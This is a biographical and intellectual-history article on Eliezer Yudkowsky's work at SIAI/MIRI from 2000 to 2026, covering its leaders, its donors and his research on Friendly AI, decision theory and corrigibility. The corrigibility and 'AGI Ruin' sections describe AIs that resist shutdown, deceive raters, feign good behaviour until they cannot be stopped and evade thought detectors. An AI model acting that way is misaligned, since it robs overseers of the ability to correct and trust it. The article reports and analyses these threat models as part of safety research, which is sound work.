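# Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute and MIRI, 2000–2026

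## The institute, his posts in it and its backers

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. He has stayed with it since its founding, mostly as a researcher and writer while others ran it. MIRI calls him a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment in its short official biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. *Time* magazine put him on its 2023 list of the hundred most influential people in AI.

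Several terms recur in his work. The leading AI companies want to build general AI, which MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes as AI able to do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to handling a social situation. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all mental abilities. Alignment is the problem of making a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Before that term came into use, Yudkowsky wrote of "Friendly AI", a superintelligence designed to be reliably good for humanity. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs when AI improves AI, and "foom" is slang for a very fast one. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may be fast or slow. Agent foundations is MIRI's mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, trust its successors and accept correction.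 The halt, which MIRI now advocates, is an internationally enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI.

### The founding and its purpose

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded SIAI with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. He had already been writing about superhuman AI for several years. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which Issa Rice first compiled, lists his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", his 1998 design document "Coding a Transhuman AI", and "The Plan to Singularity", which he posted to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000. "Singularity" was the usual word in these circles for the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence and the upheaval expected to follow.

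MIRI now says on its website that its aim in 2000 was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to Timelines, the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two versions overlap, since both describe an organisation that meant to get such an AI built. Yudkowsky's earlier activity supports the emphasis on speed. In March 1999 he launched a mailing list for people who shared "the common goal of reaching the Singularity".

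The word "Friendly" on the form may reflect the start of a change in Yudkowsky's thinking more than what the three founders intended in July 2000. MIRI says he recognised only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem at all. A nonprofit ordinarily files its return for 2000 during 2001, the year he published a long document called *Creating Friendly AI*.

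The institute rewrote its stated purpose three more times. In 2007 the purpose became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and to foster a research community around it. The 2010 version began with "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and added the general aim of helping humanity survive future technology. Since 2013 the purpose has been to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and the text ends with the option of implementing such an intelligence "as necessary". MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the tax return for 2024, still includes that option, although by then MIRI was asking governments to stop anyone from building smarter-than-human intelligence.

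### Who ran it, and what Yudkowsky did

In its first years the institute was little more than its founders, some volunteers and Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI. The institute launched Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky wrote to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence and related subjects, that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers".

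Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004 and left in early 2009. According to Timelines, under him SIAI moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor, and started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that first met at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The Summit covered brain-computer interfaces, robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI, a much wider scope than Yudkowsky's own. He spent these years writing a 2004 paper on what a Friendly AI should be made to want, chapters for the academic volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and then a very long series of blog posts.

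Ben Goertzel, rather than Yudkowsky, became director of research in 2007. He worked for SIAI only on OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at general AI, which SIAI helped to start with a grant in 2008. SIAI's support for OpenCog is in slight tension with MIRI's account that it had turned most of its research to alignment after Yudkowsky changed his mind, although one project does not disprove that account. SIAI lost interest in OpenCog after Emerson left. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, and in October of that year he published the essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

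Michael Vassar became president in February 2009 and left in 2012 to found MetaMed, a personalised medicine company. In those years Yudkowsky worked on LessWrong and his Harry Potter novel. Administration was weak at the start of Vassar's term. Two employees stole $118,803, about one or two annual salaries at an organisation of that size. An intern, Amy Willey Labenz, uncovered the theft in November 2009, and SIAI made her its chief compliance officer the next month.

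Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November, overlapping with Vassar for some months. Timelines credits him with turning around the institute's professionalism and its standing with donors. A public prompt for this came in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a long explanation of why GiveWell would not recommend SIAI. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had acquired the Summit. SIAI announced its new name, MIRI, on 30 January 2013, and by August Singularity University was also running singularity.org, the institute's former web address.

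With the conference gone, Muehlhauser said in April 2013 that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research on Friendly AI. That brought the organisation back to the subject Yudkowsky cared about most. MIRI pursued this research mainly through workshops, and held six on "Logic, Probability, and Reflection" between November 2012 and December 2013. Nate Soares, a Google engineer, attended the sixth.

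MIRI hired Soares a few months later. He became executive director in June 2015, when Muehlhauser left for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and ran the institute for eight years. During that time Yudkowsky was a senior research fellow and board member. In 2016 MIRI paid him to write about alignment for Arbital, an online reference site. In 2017 he and Soares published a paper on functional decision theory, their account of rational choice. Yudkowsky also published *Inadequate Equilibria* that year, a book about when a person can expect to do better than the expert consensus. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private by default. According to MIRI, by 2020 its leaders doubted that either their own lines of research or the wider field would produce results in time, and this doubt later led the institute to turn to public campaigning.

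### Writing as recruitment

Yudkowsky conceived his popular writing partly as a way to find staff. In his April 2003 message to the SL4 list, he wrote of a book on the theory and practice of rationality to attract the programmers he was looking for. He ended up writing it as blog posts. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky published the posts now called the Sequences there. They deal with human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. In February 2009 he used them to seed the community blog LessWrong, and he finished the series that April. The posts came out as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in March 2015.

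SIAI explained the connection to AI in a list of its accomplishments from 2009, which Timelines quotes. It said that readers who learned about cognitive biases would think more carefully about where charity does the most good and about the problems to solve before building a Friendly AI. Readers who came for advice on clear thinking could also become interested in the argument about superintelligence.

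*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* reached people with no prior interest in either. It is a fan novel in which Harry has grown up with a scientific education and tries to learn how magic works through experiments. Yudkowsky published it online chapter by chapter from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015.

The institute had some evidence, though not much, that LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel brought in people and money. In the 2009 list, SIAI called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and wrote that many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had first discovered the organisation there, but it gave no count. In a small survey, MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it, and four named the novel. Four is a small number, but MIRI depended on a few large donors. The survey could not show whether those four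 would have found MIRI without the novel.

Soares came to the institute through a workshop, and the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows program, which the Center for Applied Rationality ran, also had some success in finding staff. The center was originally called "Rationality Group". Timelines quotes a judgment that the Summit played "a key causal role" in interesting the physicist Max Tegmark in AI risk, and so in the creation in 2014 of the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit working on AI risk.

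### The backers

Individual donors provided all of SIAI's funding in its early years. The large sums came later, much of the money from people who had made theirs in software and cryptocurrency. The table below uses Timelines for gifts up to 2021 and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) for later ones.

| Date | Backer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2005 – Feb 2006 | Peter Thiel | Matched other gifts up to $100,000 |
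| Dec 2010 – Jan 2011 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Matched other gifts up to $125,000 |
| Jan 2014 | Jed McCaleb | $500,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP |
| Aug 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| Oct 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75 million over three years |
| Dec 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 in Ethereum |
| Feb 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.1 million over two years |
| Feb 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $600,000 |
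| Feb 2020 | Open Philanthropy, with Ben Delo | $7.7 million over two years |
| May and Nov 2020 | Jaan Tallinn | $280,000 and $543,000 |
| May 2021 | Anonymous | $15.6 million in the cryptocurrency MakerDAO |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4.4 million in Ethereum |
| Dec 2025 | About 350 donors, plus a matching grant | $3.4 million |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous | $2.9 million |

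How much the Atkinses gave is unclear. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the contributors who have given at least $500,000 since 2000, and the couple are not among them. But Moskovitz is not listed under his own name either, so their absence is only weak evidence that they gave less.

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, joined SIAI's board of advisors in February 2006, while his first matching offer was still running. He and later his foundation supported the institute until 2015, and the foundation is listed among donors of more than $500,000. Tallinn, one of Skype's developers, has described MIRI as a key source of his views on AI risk, and later co-founded two other organisations concerned with threats to human survival. Evans, who matched gifts alongside Tallinn in 2010, later chaired MIRI's board.

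Open Philanthropy disagreed with MIRI about AI from the start. It made its first grant in 2016 "despite our strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed". It made a much larger grant in 2017, after a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding reviewed one MIRI paper very positively. Open Philanthropy also explained that it had by then funded enough other groups in the area that money for MIRI would look less like an "outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach". Its four grants come to about $14 million, including the $1.46 million that Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, contributed to the last one. For years, then, a principal funder of Yudkowsky's institute doubted the main direction of the work it was paying for, but thought the organisation was worth having in the field.

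MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million a year of the anonymous 2021 gift until 2024, and could spend the remainder freely from 2025. According to its tax return, MIRI took in $1.5 million in 2024 and spent $6.5 million, and it covered the difference with earlier donations. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* shows about $6.1 million of time-restricted money at the end of 2024 and none a year later, which is consistent with the terms of the gift.

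By late 2025 MIRI needed new money and had already moved a large part of its budget to communications and policy. MIRI (2025) announced its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, and said it did not know how many of its past funders would support this work. Its audited accounts show that spending on research fell from $3.2 million in 2024 to $1.8 million in 2025, while spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million.

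The fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker through which Tallinn had earlier given. The total of $3.4 million was 57% of the target but still the best result of any MIRI fundraiser. MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who supplied 62% of the funds, and 195 new ones. Many earlier supporters had evidently kept giving after the institute moved from mathematics to campaigning.

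Two gifts in early 2026 then covered the shortfall. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to complete the goal, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied $6.2 million of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. MIRI estimated that the fundraiser and the two gifts together roughly tripled its reserves.

### The 2023 reshuffle and his present post

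In October 2023 MIRI announced leadership changes it had been making since the start of the year. Malo Bourgon, who had joined in 2012 and served as chief operating officer since 2016, became chief executive. Soares moved from executive director to president and kept his seat on the board. Yudkowsky replaced Evans as chair of the board, and Evans stayed on as a member. Timelines dates these changes to April 2023, but MIRI says it tried out Bourgon's new role from February and made it official in June.

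MIRI said it promoted Yudkowsky because his opinions already carried great weight in deciding its strategy, and the new title matched that influence. Soares likewise said that his handover to Bourgon largely confirmed the existing arrangement, since Bourgon had run the institute day to day for years. He added that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths until wider public attention to AI opened new political possibilities, which he thought Bourgon was better placed to use.

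The chair's influence had limits. When Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon disagreed about which technical research was most promising, the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund the work he believed in, on top of the research that MIRI paid for as an organisation. Bourgon received a budget although he had no seat on the board.

MIRI's tax return for 2024, which its chief financial officer signed on 7 November 2025, lists Yudkowsky as "Chair, Head Researcher", working forty hours a week for $599,970 in reportable pay. In May 2026, MIRI's *Team* page listed him as "Co-Founder" among both the leadership and the five-member board, and marked nobody as chair. This does not show that he had stepped down, because the December 2024 version of the page, *Our Team*, also called him "Co-Founder", and the tax return lists him as chair that year. He was probably still chair in 2026.

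## Solving safety before building superintelligence, 2000–2020

### The view he gave up

In his late teens, Yudkowsky believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and then do it. He concluded that nobody would have to give it moral goals and that the best thing anyone could do was to build it soon. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and called 2005 preferable. He was in a hurry because he expected weapons made with nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, to destroy the world unless a superintelligence arrived first. He also feared that a nervous board of directors would demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", after the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction, and he wanted the engineers to make the final decisions. If governments restricted AI research, he planned to move the project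 abroad or, if necessary, underground.

He had defended the moral premise in December 1998, in an exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a mind might recognise good and evil but have no motive to act on the difference, so designers should build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that a machine ordered to preserve humans might keep people alive for ever in torment if its definition of "human" was too rigid. He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers, and he put the chance of reaching "paradise" by coercing an AI at about 1%. He has continued to fear badly specified values, but he later dropped the belief that an AI would find good values if nobody specified any.

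Ten years later, he reconstructed his old argument in a series of autobiographical essays. According to *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he started from the possibility that life has no meaning. If it has none, every outcome has zero value and there is no reason to prefer one action over another. He reasoned that a person choosing what to do could therefore ignore this possibility and act as if life had a meaning. Humans had failed to work out what the meaning was, so they needed a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who objected that the superintelligence would kill everybody had to think either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right, and in the second case there was no reason against building it.

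The argument allows only two possibilities, that some truth about value compels every mind or that nothing has value. It leaves out the possibility that people care about staying alive but no argument compels a machine to agree with them. Yudkowsky's own diagnosis was similar, that he had equated what would compel an arbitrary mind with what people mean by "right".

### The change of mind, 2000–2003

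In 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky noticed a case he had missed. Even if life were meaningless, some people would prefer that an AI not kill them, presumably including Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute. Yudkowsky considered this a small flaw and began to work out a fallback morality to write into the AI. An email he sent to a mailing list in September 2000 supports this account. In it, he said he now believed, unlike two years earlier, that designers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life".

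For two years this changed his plans very little. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he describes Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan added to the old strategy. He dropped the idea of a huge open-source project but still planned to start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

The decisive step came from a science fiction story he was trying to write, as he recounts in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. The plot involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind planning them. He already thought of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. With the fictional effect as a further example, he saw that each was an "optimization process", which squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. Such a process needs a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function that scores those outcomes. Nothing in this description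 favours one utility function over another, so a superintelligence could steer towards anything. He looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002. He decided he had to stop and say "I'm not ready to write code", although he thought this admission greatly lowered a researcher's status. He also stopped comparing his project with its rivals, because even the most careful project would kill everyone if its design was wrong.

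Other accounts differ on the dates. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final step in 2003. Wikipedia's article on MIRI dates the institute's turn towards managing the risks of AI to 2005, the year it gives for the move to Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky says he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. The emails and papers date the start of the change to 2000, and his published work was about safety well before 2005. The main evidence for the break in late 2002 is his own memory.

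That break changed the order of the work more than its goal. In April 2003 he was still looking for programmers, and in 2004 he still described a project that would launch a superintelligence before anyone else built an unsafe one. A commenter on the 2008 essay, apparently Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, criticized this plan. The commenter thought that anyone working on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AI would take to build, so a team that solved safety before building was unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that speed is worthless until a plan is known to lead to a good outcome. Both points can be true, and together they describe the difficulty MIRI faced for the next twelve years.

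### Three design papers

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the idea of Friendly AI to any AI able to make real-world plans, including systems far beyond human ability. He therefore argued that a solution could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution would fail once the AI improved. He also said designers should assume they could not restrain the AI by force.

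The paper proposed that an AI should treat its description of its own goals as an approximation that might contain mistakes. The programmers' statements would then count as evidence about what the goals ought to be, so the AI would have a reason to accept correction. Yudkowsky's ideal was an AI that would do the friendly thing even if every programmer had defined friendliness wrongly. The paper also reviewed policy options, and its table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, argued in a critique that the institute had failed to see how important the political process was to making AI safe. Yudkowsky (2003) replied on two mailing lists.

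"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" (2002) was about how to build a mind. Yudkowsky divided general intelligence into five levels: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He also listed advantages that an AI would have over a brain, above all the ability to rewrite itself. When the draft appeared online, a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that its plan for an AI looked much like its account of human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that people could not engineer a completely alien mind because they would not understand it. He later called this an excuse, and compared it to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers.

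Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what purpose a Friendly AI should serve. He began by distinguishing what people choose from what they want. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A would follow his decision but go against what Yudkowsky calls his volition. To find a person's volition, the AI models the person's mind and estimates what they would want if they had better information, thought faster and longer, and were more the kind of person they wish to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to outgrow hatred, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

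The AI extrapolates the wishes of all humankind, modeling people as growing up together because they influence one another. It then acts where the extrapolated wishes agree. When they conflict, it considers how strong and consistent each wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, consistent wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and an extrapolated wish counts less as a reason for positive action the further it lies from anything people now understand. The AI should leave options open where the future depends on choices humanity has not yet made. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

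An obvious worry is that this lets a machine overrule people for their own good. Yudkowsky agreed that no human should be trusted to overrule another this way, and said that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thought different precautions applied to an AI, which would lack the evolved human urge to meddle. That defence depends on the extrapolation being accurate, but the paper gives no method for it. Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI takes its knowledge of Fred's brain and does "something complicated".

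He was more concerned with what he saw as the hardest task, giving an AI any goal at all that would not kill everyone by accident. An AI trained to make humans smile, for instance, might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Until somebody solved that problem, a designer's good intentions would not affect the outcome. This is also an answer to Hibbard's complaint about politics.

### Karnofsky and "tool AI"

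In "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" (2012), Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell argued that this approach might add to the danger. He thought an AI that maximised a "Friendly" utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous, because a small error in the function or its implementation could be fatal, and no theory could rule out every error in advance. He preferred what he called tool AI, which would show people what it had calculated and leave the action to them. A very powerful AI might work in the same way as Google Maps, which displays a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky also complained that the institute's predictions depended on many separate assumptions all being true.

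Yudkowsky answered the tool proposal in June 2012. He wrote that nobody could judge a superintelligence's plan for curing a disease or reorganising an economy at a glance, the way a driver can judge a route. The program would have to predict which consequences its users cared about and choose which of countless plans to show them. It would therefore, he argued, need much of the understanding of human values that the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. He also denied that the institute had overlooked an obvious idea, saying that few AI researchers had proposed it.

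His reply is convincing for plans that nobody can check, but much weaker for the many useful tasks whose results people can check. Karnofsky's point about small errors in a utility function also counts against any design that lets an AI act alone on a fixed goal. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI far more seriously.

### Trusting a successor

The 2004 paper also listed the task of keeping an AI's goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself, which Yudkowsky called "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". In 2013, he and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff showed in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" that the simplest formal version of it fails.

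Their basic model is an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal. It does its proofs in some formal system T, such as ordinary arithmetic. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that has the same goal, uses the same system T and follows the same rule. It cannot foresee every action the successor will take, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal. The reasoning goes as follows:

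1. The successor will take an action only if T proves "this action achieves the goal".
2. The agent can prove that much, because it knows the successor's rule.
3. To conclude that the action really does achieve the goal, the agent needs a further principle: if T proves a statement, the statement is true.
4. The agent must prove that principle inside T, since T is the only system it uses.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, blocks the last step. Under the theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S, then T also proves S. So if T could prove the principle for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, and the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as well as it does.

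An AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But that successor must choose a still weaker system for its own successor, so an AI that rewrote itself many times would lose some of its power to reason at each step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle but considered them only a partial answer. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities, as any real agent must, should decide whether to trust its successors.

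### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out their theory of rational choice in "Functional Decision Theory" (2017). Their standard example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle philosophers have argued over since the 1960s. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already made its prediction.

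Causal decision theory, which many philosophers favour, recommends taking both boxes. Your choice cannot change what is already in them, and whatever the opaque box holds, taking both gives you $1,000 more. The average results point the other way:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and picks the output that would have the best results wherever that procedure runs. An accurate predictor must in some way have worked through the agent's procedure. If the procedure's output is "one box", that was also its output when the predictor filled the boxes. The agent therefore takes one box and expects the million.

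An older alternative, evidential decision theory, also recommends taking one box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. The two theories disagree in a case where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Functional decision theory permits smoking, because the decision procedure's output doesn't affect the lesion.

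The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections in 2018. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had confused the best choice with the best kind of person to be. Being someone who takes one box may be an advantage, he argued, just as being known for never giving in to blackmail may be, but that does not make the act rational once the situation has arisen. He also described a case in which functional decision theory does badly by its own measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Under the theory, he should have children, because otherwise he might never have existed. People who follow causal decision theory do not have children and live happier lives.

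Will MacAskill, also a philosopher, offered a starker case in 2019. You must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will kill you if you take it. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right box, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory says to take the left box. Its defenders can reply that an agent who always takes the left box saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, which is worth the risk for anyone who values their own life at less than $10²⁶. MacAskill answers that you can already see the bomb, so it doesn't help you that the situation is rare.

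Both sides agree about the calculations but disagree about whether to judge a decision from inside the situation or from before it arose. The second view has an obvious appeal for an engineer who must choose an AI's decision procedure in advance, and Schwarz's distinction leaves room for that. MacAskill also objected that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure, which is a problem for the engineer too. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that they had no general account of what would follow if a procedure's output were different from what it is. Still, in 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy* published a defence of the theory by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein.

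### Corrigibility

A designer who expects to make mistakes will want an AI that lets people correct those mistakes. Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong called this property corrigibility in their 2015 paper "Corrigibility". They studied a simple case, an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should stop when someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause the press, and should make sure any AI it builds behaves the same way.

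An AI with an ordinary goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't pursue the goal once it has stopped. If the designers reward shutdown instead, the AI has a reason to get the button pressed. The paper examined a proposal of Armstrong's that adjusts the AI's utility function so that it expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. The AI then has no reason to interfere with the press, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button or to give its successors one. None of the proposals in the paper met every requirement, and the paper called the problem "wide open".

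Yudkowsky developed these ideas in dozens of linked articles on the reference site Arbital. He recommended there that the first powerful AI carry out limited tasks under supervision, and he left coherent extrapolated volition for a later system, a considerable retreat from the 2004 plan.

### The verdicts on the research

Before its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and outside academics to review several of MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations, and that the subject had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research it might fund. It likened the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

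Yudkowsky defended this kind of work most fully in "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), a fictional dialogue. Its characters want to reach the moon but do not yet understand gravity. They study how a cannonball might circle the Earth for ever, because people who cannot solve that simple case do not understand the subject well enough to aim a rocket. The Löbian obstacle fits this description well, since it exposed a difficulty that Yudkowsky had missed in 2004. However, the analogy assumes that the idealised problems bear on real AI as gravity bears on rockets, which the reviewers doubted. "Logical Induction" (2016), by other MIRI researchers, addressed how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. It received a favourable review before Open Philanthropy made its larger grant in 2017.

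From 2017 MIRI put much of its effort into new lines of research that it kept private, so outsiders could not judge them. In a December 2020 statement for MIRI, Soares wrote that this research had largely failed, and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The statement did not cover all of MIRI's work, and Scott Garrabrant continued to publish on agent foundations there.

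## The call to stop building superintelligence, 2022–2026

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes from its opening: "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, readers were unsure how much of it was serious. A colleague at MIRI soon explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that the only jokes were the title and an answer near the end that half-pretended the whole post was a prank. The pessimism was real, but MIRI did not require its staff to share it. In a survey a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied put the risk from AI at between 66% and 98%.

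Yudkowsky proposed that people judge their work by how much it improved humanity's odds of survival rather than by whether it would save the world, since it probably would not. He measured "dignity" as the logarithm of those odds. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. In one of his examples, which Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* reproduces, a project earns one bit by doubling the chance of survival "from approximately 0% to still approximately 0%".

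When the effect of each plan is known, this measure ranks plans in the same order as the plain probability of survival. Yudkowsky meant it to change people's state of mind. He thought that people who could not bear a low chance of success would start to assume whatever made their own plan look promising, and would then be in a poor position to use any good luck.

He also warned against desperate acts. Someone who believes the world is about to end may feel free to lie, or do something worse, to improve the odds slightly. Yudkowsky argued that people are bad at estimating such improvements and are often wrong even about whether an act will raise or lower the odds, so an act that looks terrible to most people probably does harm. This advice does not depend on his forecast, and it is relevant to what he wrote about force a year later.

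Some readers said the post persuaded them to work on alignment, and others found it crushing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish agreed that the aim should be to improve the odds but found the framing demotivating. He preferred to think like a card player with a losing hand who works out which cards could still win the game and plays as if they will come.

### "AGI Ruin"

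Yudkowsky gave his reasons that June in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a list of forty-three points about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He set a low standard for success, saying he would accept a powerful AI that did one enormously useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but he claimed that nobody would discover the textbook's contents in time.

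Yudkowsky guessed that within two years of one group becoming able to destroy the world with AI, five more would be able to, because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He argued that a careful group would therefore gain little by building an AI too weak to be dangerous. To stop all the other groups, a step he called a "pivotal act", it would need an AI so powerful that it could also kill everyone. His example was destroying every graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that companies use to train AI. He said he did not recommend this and meant it only to show how much power the task would take.

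The builders must then succeed on the first critical attempt. Engineers usually learn from failure, and they can do so with weak AI systems. But once a system can kill everyone, a failure leaves nobody to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky considered this the main source of the danger. He thought people would solve alignment within a century if they had unlimited retries.

Training offers no direct way to get the goals right on that attempt. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside a network until the network's outputs score well. The score depends on what the network does, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. For millions of years natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes. It produced people who want food, sex and friendship but rarely care about copies of their genes. While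 our ancestors lived as hunter-gatherers, those desires led to children anyway. Then people invented contraception, which let them satisfy the desire for sex without passing on their genes. In the same way, an AI might behave well throughout training because of goals that would lead it to act quite differently once it has new options.

He knew that natural selection was a single case, and that readers would point out how it differs from training a network. He answered that it is the only case in which such a process has produced general intelligence. That gives the analogy some weight, though one example cannot show how often a different process would have the same result. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was among those who disputed how much the list proved.

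Yudkowsky argues that better scoring would not remove the difficulty. When human raters supply the score, their errors follow patterns, and an AI can earn high marks by exploiting those patterns, by deceiving the raters, or eventually by taking control of the scoring.

He also expected methods that work on weak systems to fail on strong ones. A weak AI cannot realistically deceive its makers and take over, so testing it reveals little about how an AI that could do so would behave. A strong AI with goals different from its makers' would have a reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped. If researchers build a detector for hostile thoughts and train the AI until the detector finds none, they partly select for thoughts that the detector misses. Training keeps improving the AI's abilities by correcting false beliefs, which lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong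 goal as long as the AI's behaviour looks right in tests.

The remaining hope is that people could notice a wrong goal and change it, but a capable AI would have a reason to resist, and MIRI's work on corrigibility had found no satisfactory way around this. Yudkowsky compared training an AI to accept such changes to training a system that understands arithmetic to believe, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold in the training cases but fail in new ones.

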